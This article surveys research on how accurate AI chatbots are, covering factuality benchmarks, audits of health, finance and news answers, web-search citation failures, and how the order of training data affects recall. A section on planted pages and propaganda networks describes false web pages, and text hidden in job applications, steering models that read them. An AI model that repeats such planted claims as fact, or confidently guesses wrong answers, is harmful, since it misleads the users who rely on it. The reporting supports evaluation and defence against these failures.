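Of the four Google results in the table, Claude Opus 4 has the lowest accuracy, well behind the older GPT-4o, but its error rate among attempted answers is slightly better than GPT-5's. The two rankings differ because Claude Opus 4 declined almost two-thirds of the questions. Per hundred questions, it gave 16 wrong answers compared with GPT-5's 44, but also 32 fewer right ones. A resident who can phone the council when the model declines might well prefer Claude Opus 4, while somebody who checks every answer anyway would find GPT-5 more useful.

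The error rate among attempted answers can also mislead on its own, because a model that answered one question correctly and declined the other 999 would have an error rate of zero. SimpleQA therefore uses an F-score, the harmonic mean of accuracy and the share of attempted answers that are right. If a model attempts *A* of *N* questions and gets *c* right, its F-score is 2*c*/(*N* + *A*). One more attempt with a probability *p* of being right adds 2*p* to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so it raises the score on average if *p* is greater than half the current score. GPT-5 had an F-score of 52.3%, so it would have gained on average from any guess with more than a 26% chance of being right. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the F-score rewards some guessing, and suggest subtracting points for wrong answers instead.

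### Tests that penalise wrong answers

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) adopted that suggestion in *AA-Omniscience*. They work at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models and developed none of those it tested. An automated system wrote 6,000 questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering, and filtered out those that were too easy or ambiguous. In the prompt, the researchers told each model that it should answer only if it was confident and that abstaining was better than being wrong.

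The main score, the Omniscience Index, is

100 × (*c* − *i*)/(*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

where *c* is the number of correct answers, *i* the number of incorrect ones, *p* the number of partially correct ones and *a* the number of abstentions. A wrong answer costs as much as a right one earns, as with a confidence target of 0.5. A score of zero means that the model gave as many wrong answers as right ones. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero when the test was launched in November 2025.

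Jackson and colleagues also report a hallucination rate, *i*/(*p* + *i* + *a*), which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't answer correctly, not among all its answers. GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%, so it gave a wrong answer to 81% of the remaining 61%, or about 49% of all questions. In the table below, the share of wrong answers, three of the index scores and Claude 4.1 Opus's hallucination rate are approximate, because they were calculated from the published figures in the same way.

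| Model, Nov 2025 | Accuracy (%) | Hallucination rate (%) | Wrong, of all questions (%) | Omniscience Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning setting) | 39 | 81 | 49 | −10 |
| Grok 4 | 39 | 64 | 39 | 0 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36 | 49 | 31 | 4.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 26 | 22 | −6 |

GPT-5 shares first place on accuracy but ranks last of the four on the index. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, is less than half as accurate as GPT-5 but scores higher on the index because it guesses less. The index also has a weakness, since a model that declined every question would score zero and rank fourth of the 36. Jackson and colleagues consider such behavior rare in practice, as even the model that declined most often attempted 42% of the questions.

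Every model in the two tables dates from 2025 or earlier, so these launch figures do not describe the products of late 2026. Artificial Analysis updates its results as new models appear.

Google's *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes another test without search, FACTS Parametric. Its questions cover topics that interest many users, but its designers kept only questions that were difficult for models. Every answer must appear in Wikipedia, so the fact was probably in a model's training data, and a wrong answer suggests that the model failed to recall it. Wikipedia is also a source for about 3,500 of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions. These tests therefore mostly leave out a councillor who has no Wikipedia page, and models probably answer questions about her less accurately than questions about people the tests cover.

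The tests also use questions with one short answer, but a user may ask for a whole biography. Wei and colleagues leave open whether a model that does well on short answers also makes fewer errors in long ones. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) introduces a test of this, in which a model answers five short questions separately and then all five combined in one long question. A commercial model judges both sets of answers against the same references.

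### How far error rates have fallen

GPT-4o and GPT-5 answered the same SimpleQA Verified questions under the same conditions and with the same grader. GPT-4o answered 62.6% of the questions wrongly and GPT-5 43.7%, a fall of about 30%. Accuracy rose from 34.4% to 50.9%. GPT-5 declined to answer only slightly more often, so most of the drop in wrong answers came from an increase in correct ones.

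This comparison somewhat overstates GPT-5's advantage over GPT-4o. When Haas and colleagues had to choose between similar questions, they preferred those that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered wrongly. This put GPT-4o at a disadvantage, but not GPT-5, which was not used in the selection. On the original SimpleQA, with the same grader, GPT-4o's F-score was 3.5 points higher than on the new version and GPT-5's was 1.8 points lower. The gap between them was therefore about 12 points on the original and 17 on the new version. Even the smaller gap is a substantial improvement, but GPT-5 still got nearly half of its attempted answers wrong.

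Search improves accuracy on these questions far more than a new generation of models does. Haas and colleagues report near-perfect results with tools switched on, so they recommend the test only for measuring memory. Others, however, have used SimpleQA questions to test the AI Overviews in Google's search results.

### An audit of health answers

Audits of a single subject usually test chatbots as the public uses them, so some answers may draw on web pages as well as memory. These audits also assess whole replies to practical questions instead of single facts.

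In February 2025, Nicholas Tiller of Harbor-UCLA Medical Center and his colleagues asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek ten questions on each of five subjects: cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. *BMJ Open* published the results in April 2026. According to HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026), 49.6% of the 250 replies were problematic, 30% somewhat and 19.6% highly.

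Patient Safety Learning's *Generative artificial intelligence driven chatbots and medical misinformation* (2026) explains that two experts in each subject rated the replies. The researchers designed the prompts to push the chatbots towards misinformation or harmful advice. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* describes this as an increasingly common way to "stress test" chatbots, and says the questions also resembled ones people commonly ask. The chatbots often gave problematic answers to these prompts, but that doesn't mean half of all health answers are problematic, since most people don't word their questions to provoke a mistake.

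ScienceAlert reports that the chatbots refused only two of the 250 questions, and that 58% of Grok's replies were problematic, compared with 52% of ChatGPT's and 50% of Meta AI's. Each chatbot gave 50 replies, so Grok and Meta AI differ by four problematic replies, too few to rank them with any confidence. The replies were 14 months old when the results appeared, and developers had by then replaced many of the models that produced them.

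### An audit of financial answers

Saturn, a British company that sells AI software to financial advice firms, published the finance study, *Artificial Authority*, in September 2026. According to Mint's *Trusting AI with your money is subject to market risks*, Saturn commissioned the study in July and had an experienced paraplanner run it. (A paraplanner prepares the research and reports behind a financial adviser's recommendations.) The study put 121 questions about subjects such as pensions, tax, debt and student loans to each of 18 models five times, producing more than 10,000 replies.

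The headline result is that 57% of the answers were not correct. It covers 17 models, because Saturn left out one that its developer had retired. Randall (2026), in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*, gives more detail:

| Models or questions | Answers that failed (%) |
|---|---|
| All 17 current models | 57 |
| Easiest questions | 46 |
| Hard questions | 88 |
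| Free models | 63 |
| Paid models | 49 |
| Claude Opus 5 (reasoning), the best overall | 39 |
| ChatGPT-5.6 Luna (max), the best free model | 56 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, the worst free model | 82 |

Professional Adviser's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* (2026) reports that some models failed on 99% of the hard questions, which combined several tax rules and required precise figures. Even Claude Opus 5 failed on 67% of them.

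An answer could fail without being false, because to pass it had to contain every figure, rule, warning and deadline that a qualified adviser would consider essential. Passing became harder as the number of required items grew. If a model had a 90% chance of including each item, and the chances were independent, it would pass 59% of the questions that required five items and 35% of those that required ten.

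In one of Mint's examples, a free model advised a user to pay off the debts with the highest interest rates first. That is ordinary advice, but the answer failed because it didn't warn that unpaid rent or council tax can have worse consequences in Britain. Another answer falsely told a student that her loan repayments would stop once she left the UK for good.

In Randall's breakdown, 18.4% of failures left out a required figure, limit or deadline, and 37.1% were incomplete in other ways. Another 6.1% involved invented rules and 2.3% outdated guidance. If each failed answer belongs to one category, about 32% of all answers failed because they were incomplete and about 5% because they contained an invented or outdated rule. The remaining 36% of failures, about 21% of all answers, could be of either kind. Between 5% and 25% of all answers would then have a false statement as their main fault,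 well below the overall failure rate of 57%.

Saturn has a commercial interest in the result, because its customers are financial advisers, who compete with free chatbots. The strict standard is still defensible for financial advice, where a missed deadline can cost as much as a false rule. Neither Randall nor Mint says whether the models could search the web, so the 57% may not measure errors from memory alone.

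### Why the figures cannot be averaged

GPT-5's 44% on SimpleQA Verified, the 50% from the health audit and the 57% from the finance study are similar by coincidence, and they don't show that chatbots are wrong about half the time. SimpleQA excludes questions that all four of its models answered correctly, and Tiller's team wrote prompts to provoke mistakes. Both percentages would have been lower with easier questions.

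Definitions of an error differ just as much. Tiller's experts could call an answer problematic without finding a false statement in it, and Saturn's paraplanner could fail one for an omission, while SimpleQA's grader checks only whether the reply contains the right fact and doesn't contradict it. Even the term "hallucination rate" has more than one meaning. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information*, a study of answers about a skin condition, uses it for the share of references that the model made up. That share ranged from 18.2% to 50.0% for ChatGPT-5.2, but it doesn't measure the same thing as the 81% for GPT-5 on AA-Omniscience.

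Error rates for medical answers can be very different with newer models and a narrower subject. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* tested four chatbots on a wrist injury and found an inaccurate or misleading statement in 8 of 44 replies, or 18%. All eight came from Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which each had four such replies out of 11. ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity had none.

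How often a user gets wrong answers depends above all on what they ask. Suppose a model gets 1% of everyday questions wrong (an invented figure) and 44% of questions like those in SimpleQA Verified. If one in ten of a user's questions is obscure, about 5% of the answers they get will be wrong. If half their questions are about people like Hale, the figure rises to more than 22%.

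## Does searching the web make the answers reliable?

A model that searches the web doesn't need to remember where Joan Hale studied, because it can read the council's biography. On obscure facts, search clearly reduces errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 44% of the SimpleQA Verified questions wrongly from memory. In early 2026, the AI company Oumi ran the original SimpleQA questions through Google's search engine, where a Gemini model writes summaries called AI Overviews above the results. About 9% of those summaries gave a wrong answer. The models and question sets differed, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

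Search products also give links, which should let users check the answer. In Oumi's test, more than half of the correct answers contained something that the linked passages didn't support. A system can introduce an unsupported claim or a wrong answer at any of five steps: rewriting the question as a search query, choosing pages, reading them, composing an answer and adding links.

### From the question to the links

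When a system rewrites a question as a search query, it can drop a word that matters. If it shortens "Where did Councillor Joan Hale study?" to "Joan Hale university", the results may be about a dentist of the same name who trained in Leeds. The model can then summarise those results accurately and still be wrong about the councillor. Someone who grades only the finished answer can't tell whether the error came from the rewritten query or from a bad choice of pages.

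The system may also choose pages that are too old or unsuitable. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study the BBC led for the European Broadcasting Union, contains many examples. Microsoft's Copilot relied on a 2006 BBC article when it told a user worried about bird flu that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford. When asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini quoted a satirical radio segment as if it were news.

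A model can find the right page and still misread it. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* describes a question about the river west of Goldsboro, North Carolina. Google found the right tourism website, but the AI Overview named the Neuse River instead of the Little River. In another case, Google found the page that lists the cellist Yo-Yo Ma as a member of the Classical Music Hall of Fame, but the AI Overview answered that there was no record of his induction.

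To write an answer, a model combines several pages, which may come from different dates. In May 2025, Copilot named Francis as the current pope and gave the date of his death in the same reply. Models can also get a quotation wrong as they fit it into their own text. In the EBU study, 12% of the 1,053 replies that included direct quotes had significant problems with those quotes. Perplexity, an AI search product, attributed words to Birmingham City Council that the BBC could not find in the cited article or anywhere else.

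The links can lead to the wrong article, to a copy on another site or to an error page. In the Tow Center's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, a test by journalism researchers at Columbia University, ChatGPT cited a Yahoo News copy of a *USA Today* article, although *USA Today* blocks the program that collects web pages for ChatGPT. In reply to 200 prompts, Elon Musk's Grok 3 gave 154 links that led to error pages.

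### When the pages disagree

A search for Hale might return the council's biography, which gives Hull, and four local websites that give Durham because each has reworded the old newspaper article. A careful reader would count the four websites as one source. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, tested whether language models do the same.

The experiment used yes-or-no questions on which web pages disagree, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory. Naphade searched Google for the positive and negative statements of each question and kept the most relevant paragraph from each page, which produced 15,058 paragraphs for 1,635 questions. Four models first answered without any documents. For 200 randomly chosen questions, Naphade then gave each model up to ten paragraphs that contradicted its answer and recorded whether the answer changed. The paragraphs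 either came from different pages or were another language model's rewordings of a single page.

| Model | Changed its answer, different pages (%) | Changed its answer, one page reworded (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6 | 76.5 |
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 63.7 | 75.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9 | 69.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3 | 73.7 |

All four models changed their answers more often after reading several rewordings of one argument than after reading several independent arguments. When an answer did change, though, it took fewer independent arguments than rewordings. For Llama, it took an average of 1.3 independent arguments, compared with 1.7 rewordings.

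Naphade concludes that models confuse repetition with consensus when they read many documents. This is reasonable, but the writing style may also have affected the results. A language model wrote all the rewordings, and they may have been clearer than the average web page.

When the models started with one paragraph on each side, they changed their answers less often, and Llama responded more to independent pages than to rewordings. Some smaller models still favoured the rewordings. So it would help the resident if the search returned even one page that gives Hull, although the model might still follow four copies of the Durham mistake.

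The order of the documents had a small effect. When Llama was given one paragraph supporting its original answer and one against it, it was 3.5% more likely to keep that answer if the supporting paragraph came first. A search engine's ranking could therefore influence the reply by determining both which pages the model reads and which it reads first.

Naphade also asked Llama which document would change its answer most if removed, then removed each one separately to check. Llama picked the right document for only 26% of 200 questions, compared with roughly 11% for random guessing among about nine documents per question. If a product lets its model choose the links, the linked page may not be the one that most affected the answer.

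These results come from small or older models. Naphade also removed the names and dates of the sources, so the models couldn't have preferred a council's website to a gossip blog. But current products can identify where a page comes from and sometimes take that into account. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), ChatGPT warned that the reported number of signatures on a Taiwanese petition appeared to come from Chinese state media.

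### Correct answers that the links do not support

Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews at the request of *The New York Times*. It ran 4,326 searches in October 2025, when Gemini 2 generated the overviews, and repeated them in February 2026, after Google switched to Gemini 3. Oumi used one language model to judge whether each overview contained the correct answer. It used another, which it had built to detect unsupported claims, to compare every sentence with the passages Google had linked.

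As The Decoder reports, the share of correct overviews rose from 85% to 91%. But the share of correct overviews that their links did not fully support also rose, from 37% to 56%. The share of all overviews that were both correct and supported therefore fell from 0.85 × 0.63, or about 54%, to 0.91 × 0.44, or about 40%. (Oumi's own figure for the second round is 39%.)

| AI Overviews | Gemini 2, October 2025 (%) | Gemini 3, February 2026 (%) |
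|---|---|---|
| Correct and fully supported | 54 | 40 |
| Correct but not fully supported | 31 | 51 |
| Wrong | 15 | 9 |

Gemini 3 was better for users who simply believe the overview, because it was wrong less often, but worse for anyone who needs to cite a source.

Oumi counts an overview as supported only if the linked sources back everything in it, not only the answer to the question. Suppose an overview correctly states that Hale studied at Hull, links to her biography and adds that she chaired the debating society. If the linked passage doesn't mention the society, the overview counts as correct but unsupported. Oumi calls unsupported claims hallucinations, although they may be true.

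Longer overviews are also more likely to fail, just as Saturn's finance questions became harder to pass when they required more items. Oumi found that the linked passages supported only 67% of individual claims in the second round, so each added claim makes an overview less likely to be fully supported. If Gemini 3 wrote longer overviews than Gemini 2, that could explain some of the fall from 54% to 40%.

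Oumi may also have marked some claims as unsupported when the linked page did support them. Google's links usually point to a particular passage, and Oumi checked the claims against only that passage. The New York Times' *How Accurate Are Google’s A.I. Overviews?* describes the failures as links to websites that did not completely support the information. Oumi's method can't establish that, because the missing support might have been elsewhere on the page.

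Another weakness is that the graders are AI models, which make mistakes, as the models they grade do. Oumi checked samples of their work by hand. In one sample of 25 correct overviews, it found no false positives and about 3% false negatives. But a grader that makes no mistakes in 25 independent cases could still have a true error rate of about 11%. Oumi also names GPT-5 as the correctness grader in one place and GPT-4 in another. Consistent grader errors would affect the percentages in each round more than the change between the two rounds. Oumi has a commercial interest as well, since it sells tools for building models like its grader.

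Google spokesperson Ned Adriance said the study had "serious holes", objecting that SimpleQA contains incorrect information and does not reflect what people search for. The first objection has some merit. OpenAI estimated from its own check that about 3% of the questions are faulty, so faulty questions could account for up to a third of the 9% of overviews that Oumi marked wrong. They can't explain why some overviews weren't supported by their sources, because Oumi checked for support in the linked passages, not in SimpleQA's answers.

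The second objection matters most for a widely repeated estimate that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. Five trillion searches a year come to about 570 million an hour, and 9% of those is about 51 million. That figure would be right only if every search produced an AI Overview and were as hard as a SimpleQA question. Oumi's program had to repeat some searches because no overview appeared, and OpenAI chose the SimpleQA questions for their difficulty. The real number must be lower, though nobody outside Google can calculate it.

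Some of the sources Google chose were weak. Facebook was the second most common of the 5,380 sources the overviews cited, and Reddit was the fourth. One overview gave the wrong opening year for the Bob Marley Museum after drawing on a Facebook post, a travel blog and a Wikipedia page with conflicting information. But the overviews cited Facebook in 5% of correct answers and 7% of incorrect ones, and this small difference doesn't show that avoiding Facebook would prevent many errors.

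### Finding a known article

In February 2025, the Tow Center tested whether eight AI search tools could find a particular page, which SimpleQA does not test. The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 news publishers and chose an excerpt from each article that returned the original among the first three results when pasted into a normal Google search. They gave the tools these excerpts and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address.

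The tools gave incorrect answers to more than 60% of the 1,600 queries. The error rate ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of 200 articles. Only 15 of its replies expressed doubt, and it never declined to answer. Copilot was the only tool that declined more questions than it answered.

The paid products Perplexity Pro and Grok 3 identified more articles correctly than their free counterparts, but also made more errors because they declined to answer less often. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 differed in the same way when they answered without searching the web.

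Some failures had a legitimate cause. Several publishers had told the companies not to crawl their sites, so a tool might have been unable to open the article, though it should then have reported that. Perplexity Pro still identified nearly a third of the 90 excerpts from articles that it should not have been able to read, possibly through copies on other sites. Permission to use a publisher's articles didn't guarantee that a tool could identify them. ChatGPT identified only one of ten excerpts from the *San Francisco Chronicle*, whose owner has a partnership with OpenAI, and it gave no web address for that one.

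The Tow Center submitted each excerpt to each tool only once, and it acknowledges that people don't normally search with excerpts. The error rate of more than 60% measures how often the tools of early 2025 failed to find and cite an article correctly, not how often they stated false facts about the world.

### Questions about the news

The EBU and the BBC used questions that audiences had asked, such as "Is Türkiye in the EU?" and "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?" Twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Journalists from the broadcasters rated 2,709 replies for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and any slant the assistant had added.

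The headline figure in the EBU's announcement, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), is 45%. This is the share of replies with at least one significant problem of any kind, including a missing link or too little context. Significant accuracy problems, which are closer to what most people would understand by misrepresentation, affected 20% of replies.

| Assistant | Any significant problem (%) | Significant problem with sourcing (%) |
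|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76 | 72 |
| Copilot | 37 | 15 |
| ChatGPT | 36 | 24 |
| Perplexity | 30 | 15 |

Gemini ranked last by a wide margin because of its sourcing. The four assistants were about equally accurate, with significant accuracy problems in 18% to 22% of replies, so a user who never opened the links would have had little reason to avoid Gemini in particular.

The subject made a large difference. Excluding sourcing problems, 9% of replies about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant problem, compared with 47% of replies about deaths in the Myanmar earthquake. The death toll kept rising after the earthquake, so a search could return older articles with outdated numbers alongside newer ones. All four assistants had trouble with this question.

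The prompts may have made some replies worse. Each broadcaster asked the assistants to use its own material where possible, and Gemini quoted the satirical segment after being told to use Radio France. The broadcasters also have an interest in the result, because they compete with the assistants for readers and want regulators to act. But many of the errors are easy to verify, whatever the broadcasters' interests. For example, three replies named Francis as pope weeks after his successor's election.

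An earlier BBC study allows a limited comparison over time. The share of BBC-rated replies with a significant problem fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% in mid-2025, even though the first round mostly used paid versions and the second used free ones. Significant accuracy problems fell less, from 31% of replies to 25%. With only 362 replies in the first round and 237 in the second, that smaller drop could be due to chance.

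### The same question on different days

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported in August that several models gave misinformation about fake content and false claims circulating online. They did so both before and after Full Fact wrote about the claims. Publishing a correct page therefore doesn't guarantee a correct answer, because the system still has to find the page and rely on it.

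The charity Full Fact later tested whether chatbots' answers stay the same. Its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes how staff put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and graded the replies to 22 of the questions by hand. The test began in mid-July 2026 and covered ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, according to *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, an article by TRT Haber, the Turkish public broadcaster's news service.

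The chatbots answered many questions accurately, and none repeated the main false claims about the more sensitive political subjects. They did worse on facts that had recently changed and on rules that differ between the four nations of the UK. Several described one nation's rule as if it applied across the UK.

On 15 September, DeepSeek still gave Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. England last won a major football tournament in 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship. Several models gave that year on some days and 2022 on others. A user who asks once sees only one of these answers, and both are worded with equal confidence.

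One error came from combining figures whose dates didn't match. Asked how many migrants had reached the UK in small boats in the first half of 2026, Gemini took the total up to 1 August (14,526), subtracted the arrivals in July (2,316) and answered 12,210. That result wrongly includes the people who arrived on 1 August. Someone who opened the sources would have found both original numbers and might not have noticed the mistake.

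Some of the outdated answers may have come from the model's training data, since a chatbot doesn't necessarily search the web every time. Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, called on the companies to make their models check live, authoritative sources for facts that change.

### Planted pages

Somebody can also publish a false page to change what AI systems tell their users. Unlike poisoned training data, the page doesn't change the model's weights, and it takes effect as soon as the system retrieves it. Text planted in a job application can affect a model that reads it in much the same way. In February 2026, a BBC reporter planted a page about an invented contest, and some, but not all, AI systems repeated the story as fact.

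It is especially easy to mislead a model with a planted page about an invented contest, because no honest page exists to contradict it. A false page about the pope would compete with thousands of accurate articles. Hale's case is closer to that of the contest, since only three pages mention her degree and one more could change the balance.

Google says its protections cover this kind of abuse. Adriance told *The New York Times* that the company's AI search features use the same ranking and safety protections that keep most spam out of its search results, according to Popular Science's *Study: Google’s AI Overviews show millions of wrong answers every hour*. A ranking system can recognise much ordinary spam by its links and style, but those signals help less when a page looks normal and only its facts are invented.

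### Do propaganda networks steer chatbots?

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, has argued that governments exploit the same weakness on a large scale. In August 2025, it tested ten chatbots with false claims about the news. The chatbots repeated the claims in 35% of cases, about double the rate a year earlier, according to The Decoder's *Leading AI chatbots are now twice as likely to spread false information*. Over the same period, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero.

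Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) points to two changes developers had made since the previous test: the chatbots declined fewer questions, and they could now search the web. The published figures give a rough idea of how much each contributed. If the earlier rate was about 17.5%, the chatbots had answered 69% of the questions and repeated the false claim in about a quarter of those answers. If they had then answered the remaining questions with the same error rate, the overall rate would have risen to about 25%. The other ten points of the increase may have come from harder questions among those they used to decline, or from misleading pages they found.

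The share of false claims that the chatbots repeated doubled, but the share they rejected also rose, from about 51% to 65%. These percentages assume that a chatbot either repeats a claim, rejects it or declines to answer.

NewsGuard attributes part of the problem to networks such as Pravda, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin sites. One Pravda story was that Igor Grosu, the leader of the Moldovan parliament, had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep, and six of the ten chatbots repeated it as fact. After Copilot stopped quoting the network's sites directly, it used the network's posts on a Russian social media platform instead.

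Other researchers attribute such answers to a lack of good pages on the subject. They think a chatbot cites the network because the search finds little else, and that the number of sites in the network matters less. If they are right, journalists and fact-checkers can help by publishing accurate pages, whereas developers should block the networks if their volume is the cause.

The Grosu story doesn't settle the dispute, because few reputable outlets outside Moldova would have had reason to write about it. In the 2026 NPR and NewsGuard test, by contrast, testers asked chatbots why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery on its own territory. Russia had shelled it, and pro-Kremlin outlets had blamed Ukraine. Every chatbot rejected the premise. News organisations had presumably covered the attack widely, which would have given the chatbots good pages to draw on. This fits the explanation based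 on gaps, but two examples are weak evidence, and the chatbots had a year to improve between them.

Models kept making errors after Full Fact had published its articles, so a gap can't be the whole explanation. The two accounts are also compatible. Naphade's experiment suggests that rewording one claim on many pages helps most when no page contradicts it, so a network would have the greatest effect on subjects that others have neglected.

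NPR and NewsGuard also compared the chatbots with ordinary search engines. They wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran or Russia had spread between December 2025 and July 2026. The chatbots rejected the false story about three-quarters of the time on average. NPR counted a chatbot as failing outright if it did not challenge the story at all, and a search engine as failing outright if all the relevant links on its first page gave only false information. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines, even though a single accurate link was enough for a search engine to pass.

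The AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as the search engines listed them. If the networks had found a special way to influence chatbots, the chatbots should have cited those sites more often than the search engines listed them. But the test used only English, and results could be worse in languages with less independent news.

The summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots and failed more often than the links below them. Google's AI Overviews rejected most of the false stories, while Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to reject most of the ones they covered. Bing produced a summary for fewer than half of the 30 questions, so its result is based on fewer than 15 answers.

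Google objected that many of the "failed" replies had given useful context and links, and that the questions were rare. It had already updated some of the answers. Microsoft's search engine no longer produces a summary for the failed questions that NPR sent the company. These changes help people who ask the same questions, but they don't show how the products would handle new false stories.

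## Does the order of the training data change what a model says?

DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister two months after Andy Burnham had replaced him. If it answered from memory, one likely reason is that its training text had far more pages with the old answer than with the new one. The order of the pages may also matter, because a model trains on texts in sequence, and a text near the end can have a different effect from the same text near the beginning.

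In *Specialists Learn Faster* (2026), Zhao and Zhu of the University of Rochester trained models on the careers of thousands of invented people. One of these people, John Ivy Bi, works at Under Armour in 2010 and at Google in 2020.

### How a later text overwrites an earlier one

Each training text adjusts weights that earlier texts have already shaped. A toy model with a single weight *w* shows how this can make order matter. The model assigns a probability of *p* = 1/(1 + e^−*w*) to "Google" as Bi's employer and 1 − *p* to "Under Armour". At the start *w* is zero, so each has 50%. Training minimizes the negative log probability of the employer named in each text. With a step size of 1, each text that names Google adds 1 − *p* to *w*, and each text that names Under Armour subtracts *p*.

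Ten texts about Under Armour lower Google's probability to 9%. If ten texts about Google follow, they raise it to 52% after the third and 87% after the tenth. In the reverse order, the same twenty texts leave Under Armour at 87%. If the two kinds of text alternate, the probability ends up between 43% and 57%. A few new texts can undo many older ones because an unexpected answer causes a larger adjustment than an expected one.

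A real model has billions of weights and can use the date in a question to tell the two employers apart. But it also stores many facts in the same weights, so training on texts about other people can disrupt what it has learned about Bi. Finding out which of these matters more requires experiments. Researchers call the stronger influence of late texts a recency effect, and the lasting influence of early texts on later learning a primacy effect.

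The order of words within a text causes a different problem. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues described the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on "A is B" often fails to answer questions that start from B. A model trained on "John Ivy Bi is the inventor of the folding kayak" may correctly answer what Bi invented but not who invented the folding kayak. Moving the sentence to another point in training would not help, because its words would still be in the same order.

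### Why developers shuffle, and what they save for last

Developers usually shuffle their training texts so that no single year or subject fills the end of training. As Zhao and Zhu point out, shuffling leaves the overall goal the same, because the average of −log *p* over the whole collection is the same in any order. But each short stretch of training then contains a bit of everything, so the adjustments from each stretch also help the model predict later texts. In Zhao and Zhu's experiments, a model trained on shuffled texts could answer questions from parts of the collection it had not yet reached.

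Several developers still save selected text for the end of training. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining: An Analysis of Learning Dynamics* (Elgaar and Amiri, 2026) lists some published examples. Meta changed its mix of sources while training Llama 3. OLMo 2, an open model, had a long first training stage and then a shorter one with more high-quality text. Olmo 3 added another stage for long documents.

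The end of training is a good place for valuable text because nothing comes afterwards to overwrite it. Developers also lower the learning rate there (the size of each adjustment to the model's weights) so that the weights settle. Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training*, took a model trained on web pages from 2018 to 2021 and ran its last 30,000 steps on pages from 2024 instead of 2021. Its score on OLMES, a set of general knowledge and language tests, rose from 71.7% to 73.2%. They attribute the gain to the better quality of the 2024 pages. The result shows that the choice of final text matters, but not how much of the gain came from its position, because they did not try the 2024 pages earlier in training.

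### Web pages in date order

The same researchers, from the Paris laboratory Kyutai, also compared the two orders over a whole training run. They trained two models, each with 6 billion weights, on 2.5 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive that copies web pages at regular intervals. One model received the pages in random order and the other in date order, with about 315 billion tokens for each year. The researchers saved a finished version of the date-ordered model after each year's data.

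The test questions come from Wikidata, the database that accompanies Wikipedia, and each asks about a specific year. They cover 7,167 pairs of a subject and a relation, such as the Charlotte Hornets and their head coach. The answer for every pair changed at least twice between 2018 and 2025. Most of the pairs concern sports, awards and official positions. For a given year, the model ranks four possible answers, and where possible the wrong ones are correct for a nearby year. For example, James Borrego, who coached the Hornets in 2019, is a wrong answer for 2024, when Charles Lee had the job. Random guessing would be right about a quarter of the time.

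The two models finished with comparable scores on OLMES. The shuffled model had led for about half of the training, and the chronological model caught up in the final third. On the dated questions they differed, and the chronological model did best on recent years:

| Year in the question | Chronological model, right answers (%) |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 34.1 |
| 2019 | 33.2 |
| 2020 | 32.4 |
| 2021 | 33.8 |
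| 2022 | 35.2 |
| 2023 | 38.2 |
| 2024 | 38.6 |
| 2025 | 38.3 |

The shuffled model's accuracy peaked on questions about 2015 and 2020, then fell almost to the level of guessing for 2024. Fabre and colleagues found a similar decline in released models such as Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Qwen3, including for years before their training text ended. A larger model from the same family was more accurate in every year but declined in the same way. One possible reason is that old pages stay online and appear in successive snapshots, so a shuffled model is trained on them until the end.

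Kyutai had trained the shuffled model before this project began, on snapshots from 2020 to 2024, whereas the chronological run used snapshots from 2018 to 2025. The 2025 text could have helped the chronological model even with questions about 2024, because pages from 2025 still mention the previous year's coaches and prizewinners. But each yearly version of that model did best on the year before its own text ended, so the version that stopped in 2024 did best on questions about 2023. The shuffled model, whose text also ended in 2024, last peaked on questions about 2020.

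The shuffled model probably also had more text from each of the years the runs shared, since 2.5 trillion tokens over five years is about 500 billion a year. So a lack of recent text doesn't explain its poor results for 2024. Chance could explain part of the gap, because the comparison uses only one full run for each order.

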